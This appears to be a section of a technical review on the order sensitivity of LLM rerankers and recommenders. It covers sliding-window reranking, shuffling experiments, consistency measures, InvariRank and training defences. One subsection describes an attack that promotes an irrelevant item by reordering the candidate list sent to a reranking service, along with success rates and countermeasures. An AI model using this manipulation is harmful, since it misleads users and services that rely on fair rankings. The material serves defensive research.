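| Shared positions with distillation | Higher for two of three models | 1.8% of items in 16-bit arithmetic | Brief training of added weights | 7 billion |

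All of these models are small by current standards. Set-LLM's results suggest that larger models may gain little average accuracy from an invariant design, even if their accuracy under the worst input order improves a lot. It is unclear whether the same holds for frontier models, which are usually more stable already.

A developer can also combine this training with a method that guarantees order independence, for instance by sorting the elements by content before passing them to a model trained with PEARL. If a change in wording alters the sorted order, the training should reduce the resulting change in the model's output.

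## How far do rerankers and recommenders depend on the initial order?

Search engines and recommenders usually work in two stages. A fast retriever picks perhaps 100 candidates out of millions, for example by matching words with BM25, and a slower model, the reranker, reorders them. The reranker's input therefore always has an order, which is usually informative because the retriever lists its highest-scoring candidates first.

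Most studies measure ranking quality by nDCG@10, which covers the top ten places. A relevant document at rank r contributes 1/log₂(r + 1), and nDCG divides the total by the highest total possible. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when second and 0.5 when third.

### Alone, in pairs or as a list

A pointwise reranker scores each candidate in a separate run, so no score can depend on the other candidates or their order. A list of 100 candidates takes 100 runs.

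A pairwise reranker uses a language model to pick the better of two candidates. Comparing every pair in a list of 100 takes 4,950 runs, or 9,900 if each pair is tried in both orders. Sorting algorithms need far fewer comparisons, but they rely on consistent answers. *LLM-RankFusion* shows that language models often give inconsistent ones. Swapping two passages can reverse the model's choice, and its choices can form cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. When that happens, the sorted list depends on which comparisons the algorithm makes, and therefore on the starting order.

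A listwise reranker reads many candidates in one prompt and ranks them together. This takes few runs and lets the model compare candidates directly. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) rates order sensitivity as low for pointwise methods, medium for pairwise methods and high for listwise methods.

Pointwise methods can still depend on the initial order, because programs usually leave tied candidates in the retriever's order. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) tested Jev 1.14 by asking it one yes/no question per passage. The model rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so passages can tie. Breaking ties at random lowered nDCG@10 from 0.346 to 0.279 on Touché-2020, an argument-retrieval test set, but changed it by at most 0.012 on eight other test sets.

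### One pass of a sliding window

Early chat models couldn't rank 100 passages in one prompt. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankGPT, which ranks the passages in overlapping windows, starting at the bottom of the list. The paper's example has eight passages, a window of four and a step of two. Suppose passages A to H run from best to worst, the list starts in reverse order, and the model sorts every window perfectly.

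| Step | List |
|---|---|
| Start | H G F E D C B A |
| Sort places 5–8 | H G F E A B C D |
| Sort places 3–6 | H G A B E F C D |
| Sort places 1–4 | A B G H E F C D |

A and B reach the top, but C, the third-best passage, ends up seventh. Only two passages move from one window to the next, so C and D drop out after the first step. G finishes third because it started near the top and was compared with only three others. A passage that starts in first place can't fall below fourth, however bad it is.

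With a window of w passages that moves in steps of s, even a perfect model is certain to rank only the best w − s passages correctly in one pass. *ListT5* (2024) notes that a window of five with a step of four carries only one passage forward, so one pass can guarantee only the top place. *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) plotted passages' ranks before and after a pass with a real model and found many relevant ones "trapped" near where they started.

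Sun and colleagues used windows of 20 passages and steps of 10 in their experiments. With these settings, a perfect model would always get the top ten right, whatever the starting order. A passage that starts in the top ten appears only in the last window, but one that starts in the last ten must finish in the top half of eight windows in a row to get there. If a real model keeps a relevant passage in the top half of each window 90% of the time, one that starts in the last ten reaches the last window with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%.

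### Shuffling the retriever's list

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of the starting order with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 43 search queries, with 100 passages each.

| Starting order | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.658 |
| Reversed | 0.328 |
| Random | 0.252 |
| BM25 order, no reranking | 0.506 |

When the passages came in random order, the reranked list was only half as good as the one BM25 produced without any language model. Errors that accumulate over the windows can explain part of this. Another possible cause is that rerankers sometimes leave passages out of their rankings. According to Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, programs commonly append the missing passages in their input order, which brings the starting order back into the result.

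Newer models can read all 100 candidates at once, which removes the window problem. In November 2026, Gruber gave decision models one multiple-choice question per query, with the candidates as options, and used each option's probability as its score. The table shows nDCG@10 on SciFact, where the task is to find evidence for scientific claims. BM25 alone scores 0.679.

| Model | BM25 order | Shuffled |
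|---|---|---|
| Gemini Decision 1 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.782 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 0.525 | 0.180 |

Two of the five models had no drop in score, while Drex Max's score fell by two thirds. Drex Max scored 0.793 when given the passages one at a time, so it can assess them well, but it seems to fail at comparing 100 passages in one prompt.

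The retriever's order helped less where the retriever was poor. On two sets of queries that require reasoning, BM25 scored only 0.181 and 0.247, and shuffling left the score of Perplexity Decider v1.2 unchanged on one and lowered it by 0.014 on the other. Shuffling lowered the average score of v1.3 over six families of test sets from 0.538 to 0.520.

Gruber argues that relying on a good first-stage order does no harm in practice, because the candidates arrive already sorted. That is reasonable when the order is real evidence, as search rank can be. Relying on the order becomes risky when a program merges results from two search engines without a common ranking, or when someone else controls the order.

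*More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the candidates lowered nDCG@10 by up to 0.131. Five repeated runs in one order gave the same score to four decimals, so the losses in these experiments aren't random variation between runs.

### Kendall's τ and unstable preferences

An average score can stay the same while the ranking changes, so researchers also compare rankings directly. Kendall's τ, which Chen and colleagues used to describe the order of premises, can also compare a reranker's outputs. If a reranker returns ABCD for one input order and BADC for another, they agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The average τ over many input orders is 1 only if the ranking never changes. Because τ counts every pair equally, a swap at the bottom of the list lowers it as much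 as a swap at the top, whereas nDCG@10 depends mostly on the top.

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, tested three models with three to seven billion parameters on film and book recommendations. The models ranked each list of 25 candidates in 20 random input orders. The same prompt always gave the same ranking, so any variation came from the order. Without fine-tuning, τ between rankings from different input orders averaged 0.58 to 0.70, so two such rankings disagreed on the order of 15 to 21% of pairs on average.

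One of their two further measures was pairwise instability. They grouped the runs by whether each of two candidates was near the start, middle or end of the input, then took the largest gap between groups in how often one candidate beat the other. This probably exaggerates the effect of position, because each of the nine combinations of regions occurs only about twice in 20 runs, so one reversal can produce a gap of 0.5 or 1.

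Bito and colleagues measure global inconsistency as the share of pairwise preferences that contradict the single best-fitting ranking. If three runs return ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority preferences form a cycle, and even the best-fitting ranking contradicts four of the nine pairwise preferences, so the inconsistency is 0.44. But a high value doesn't prove that there are cycles. If half the runs return ABC and half return CBA, every pair is tied and the inconsistency is 0.5. They didn't count cycles separately.

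The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 3B on films. The hit rate is the share of lists with at least one relevant film in the top five.

| Method | Hit rate | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.6% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Three shuffled runs combined | 54.8% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| SGS | 56.3% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| STELLA | 59.2% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

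SGS picks the top candidate, removes it, reshuffles the rest and repeats, which takes 25 runs for 25 candidates. STELLA estimates the model's position bias in advance and corrects for it over up to ten runs. STELLA had the highest hit rate and gave all input positions a more even chance of reaching the top five, so it would have been rated one of the fairest methods in an audit of average exposure. Yet its rankings for different input orders had almost nothing in common, as its low τ shows. This may be because it updates its estimates using only the candidate the model ranks first, which provides little information about how to order the rest.

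Combining more orders, as Tang and colleagues do with 20 shuffles, can raise agreement further, but each extra order takes another run.

### InvariRank

InvariRank, the recommender from *One Pass, Any Order*, removes the dependence on initial order by design, in a single run. The prompt contains an instruction and the user's history, followed by the candidates. As in Set-Based Prompting, the attention mask keeps the candidates from attending to each other, and they all start at the same position, right after the history.

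A candidate's score $s_i$ is the average log-probability of its tokens. Training compares the scores of candidates with different relevance. For each pair in which i is more relevant than j, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij}=|\Delta\text{nDCG}_{ij}|\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\sigma(s_i-s_j)}\big),$$

where σ is a constant and ΔnDCG is the change in nDCG if the two trade places. Suppose the only relevant film is ranked third. Swapping it with the first film would raise nDCG by 0.5, and swapping it with the second by 0.13. Training therefore puts almost four times as much weight on overtaking the first film.

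The paper compares InvariRank with ordinary listwise fine-tuning, which uses the same loss but a causal mask and normal positions. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | Films, nDCG@10 | Films, τ | Books, nDCG@10 | Books, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.886 | 0.411 | 0.776 |
| InvariRank | 0.817 | 0.988 | 0.387 | 0.983 |

Changing the input order of a list of 25 films reverses the ranking of about 17 of its 300 pairs with ordinary fine-tuning and fewer than two with InvariRank. In exact arithmetic, InvariRank should produce the same ranking for both orders (τ = 1). The paper doesn't explain the remaining reversals, but rounding errors are a likely cause, as in other networks of this kind.

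An ablation on films tested the mask and the positions separately.

| Version | nDCG@5 | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared positions only | 0.247 | 0.539 |
| Attention mask only | 0.730 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.726 | 0.988 |

Most of the effect came from the mask. The very low quality with shared positions alone may be due to a problem with that training run, since Zhang and colleagues later got an nDCG@10 of 0.769 from the same combination.

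With the mask in place, each score depends only on the user context and that one item:

$$s_i=g(\text{user context},\,c_i).$$

InvariRank is listwise only in training. When it ranks, scoring each of the 25 candidates in a separate run would give the same result, so it can't compare them. For example, if the list includes two editions of the same novel, it can't rank the second one lower for adding nothing new.

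A reranker can compare documents with each other without depending on their initial order. *SetRank* (2019) represented each document as a list of features and let documents attend to each other without positions. Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) built *Set-Encoder*, a text reranker in which passages exchange information in a permutation-invariant way. It matched leading listwise models and had a particular advantage over pointwise ones when novelty mattered.

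### Promoting an item by reordering the list

In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang and colleagues treat order sensitivity as a security problem. They imagine a client who sends an ordered list to a reranking service, sees the resulting ranking, and tries to promote one item by changing only the order of the list.

They fine-tuned eight models and tested each on 300 lists of 25 candidates from each of three domains. In each list, they picked one item with zero relevance, meaning the user had no recorded later interaction with it. They ran the list in 50 random orders and kept the order in which the item ranked highest. The attack succeeded if the item's average rank was outside the top five but its best rank was within it. The table shows the success rates for the Qwen3 models.

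| Model size | Films | Fashion | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.0% | 35.3% | 49.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.0% | 22.7% | 42.7% |
| 4 billion | 10.0% | 38.7% | 49.7% |
| 8 billion | 9.7% | 31.7% | 57.0% |
| 14 billion | 14.0% | 27.3% | 47.7% |

The highest rate was 57%, for the 8-billion-parameter model on books. This is the share of items that reached the top five in at least one of 50 orders, not the chance of success with a single order. For Llama 3.2 3B on films, the rate rose from 2.3% with one order to 12.0% with 50. If a reranker ranked at random, nearly every item would reach the top five at least once in 50 orders, because each would have a 20% chance each time.

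Larger models weren't consistently less sensitive to order. Each figure is based on 300 items, which gives a standard error of up to three points, so some of the differences between sizes are due to chance. Domain mattered much more than size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that descriptions of books and fashion items are less informative about what a user will like, so position has more influence. This fits the finding that reordering answer options changes a model's choice mostly when the options are close in probability.

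Across the 24 combinations of model and domain, attacks succeeded more often where τ under random shuffling was lower (correlation −0.97). Much of this reflects differences between domains. After controlling for domain, the correlation was −0.78, and among the eight models on films it wasn't statistically significant. The measure therefore seems more useful for identifying risky uses than for choosing between models. It also doesn't identify which individual lists are at risk. That task is harder, and Du's two-order scores did poorly on it for unseen orders.

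Telling the model to ignore the order didn't help. Five such instructions, from a short command to a list of rules, left the success rate on films at 12 to 13%.

Shuffling the list before the model reads it wouldn't be enough either if clients can repeat a request, because they would get a new random order each time and could keep the best result. Sorting the candidates by a fixed identifier would block this attack without extra runs, but some items would then always get the better positions.

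### Augmentation, penalties and architecture

Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of training a more robust reranker. Order augmentation trains the model on shuffled lists. A consistency penalty runs each list in two orders and adds a cost when the results differ. If $p^{(1)}$ and $p^{(2)}$ are the probabilities that softmax produces from the candidates' scores in the two orders, the total loss is

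$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(1)}\,\|\,p^{(2)}\big).$$

With two candidates, the penalty is 0.09λ if the probabilities are (0.8, 0.2) in one order and (0.6, 0.4) in the other, and zero if the probabilities are the same in both orders. Architectural invariance is the paper's version of InvariRank. The table gives nDCG@10 for Llama 3.2 3B, with the attack's success rate in brackets.

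| Training | Films | Fashion | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 (12.0%) | 0.449 (29.7%) | 0.618 (48.0%) |
| Order augmentation | 0.849 (11.7%) | not tested | not tested |
| Consistency penalty | 0.777 (0.7%) | 0.424 (4.7%) | 0.552 (6.7%) |
| Architectural invariance | 0.784 (0.0%) | 0.424 (0.3%) | 0.510 (0.0%) |

Augmentation improved the ranking but left the attack almost as effective as before. The penalty blocked most attacks, and the architecture blocked nearly all. On films and fashion, the two lowered ranking quality by similar amounts. On books, the penalty preserved more quality, perhaps because it still let the model compare candidates.

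The worse performance on books may be specific to how the researchers built the lists. Their retriever found only about 1% of the books that users went on to choose, so the researchers added the chosen books to the lists themselves. A model that compares candidates could learn to pick the added book because it doesn't resemble the others, which wouldn't help in a real store.

The failure of augmentation seems to contradict Qiao and colleagues' finding that it is very effective for passage reranking. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without augmentation and averaged nDCG@10 over ten test sets.

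| Training lists | Retriever's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.502 | 0.403 |
| Random shuffles | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| Balanced positions and reweighted loss | 0.524 | 0.520 |

In Qiao and colleagues' original training lists, the relevant passages tended to be near the top, so a model could learn to favour early positions unless the lists were shuffled. Zhang and colleagues had placed the added relevant items at random positions from the start, so augmentation probably had little position bias to correct. Zhang and colleagues' attack also searches for the best of 50 orders, while Qiao and colleagues measured average quality, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

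A consistency penalty doesn't have to lower ranking quality. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, trained models to grade 20 passages in one prompt. In addition to the usual loss for matching a teacher's grades, they penalized the variance of each passage's score over N orders:

$$\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{mean}_d\big(s_i(d)-\bar s(d)\big)^2,$$

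where $s_i(d)$ is the score of passage d in order i and $\bar s(d)$ is its average. Scores of 0.7 and 0.5 in two orders, for example, contribute 0.01. The first term is necessary because a model that gave every passage the same score would have no variance at all.

The penalty is meant for programs that keep every passage scoring above a threshold. If a passage scores 0.52 in one order and 0.48 in another, a threshold of 0.5 keeps it in the first order and drops it in the second, even if the ranking is identical. Five trained models had nearly equal ranking quality, within 0.010 nDCG@10, but the overlap between the passages they kept before and after a reshuffle ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The model trained with the penalty was the most stable. When a second model answered questions from the top passages, reordering changed its answer 12.5% of the time with this training, compared with 14.9%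 to 16.4% for three other methods that also used several orders.
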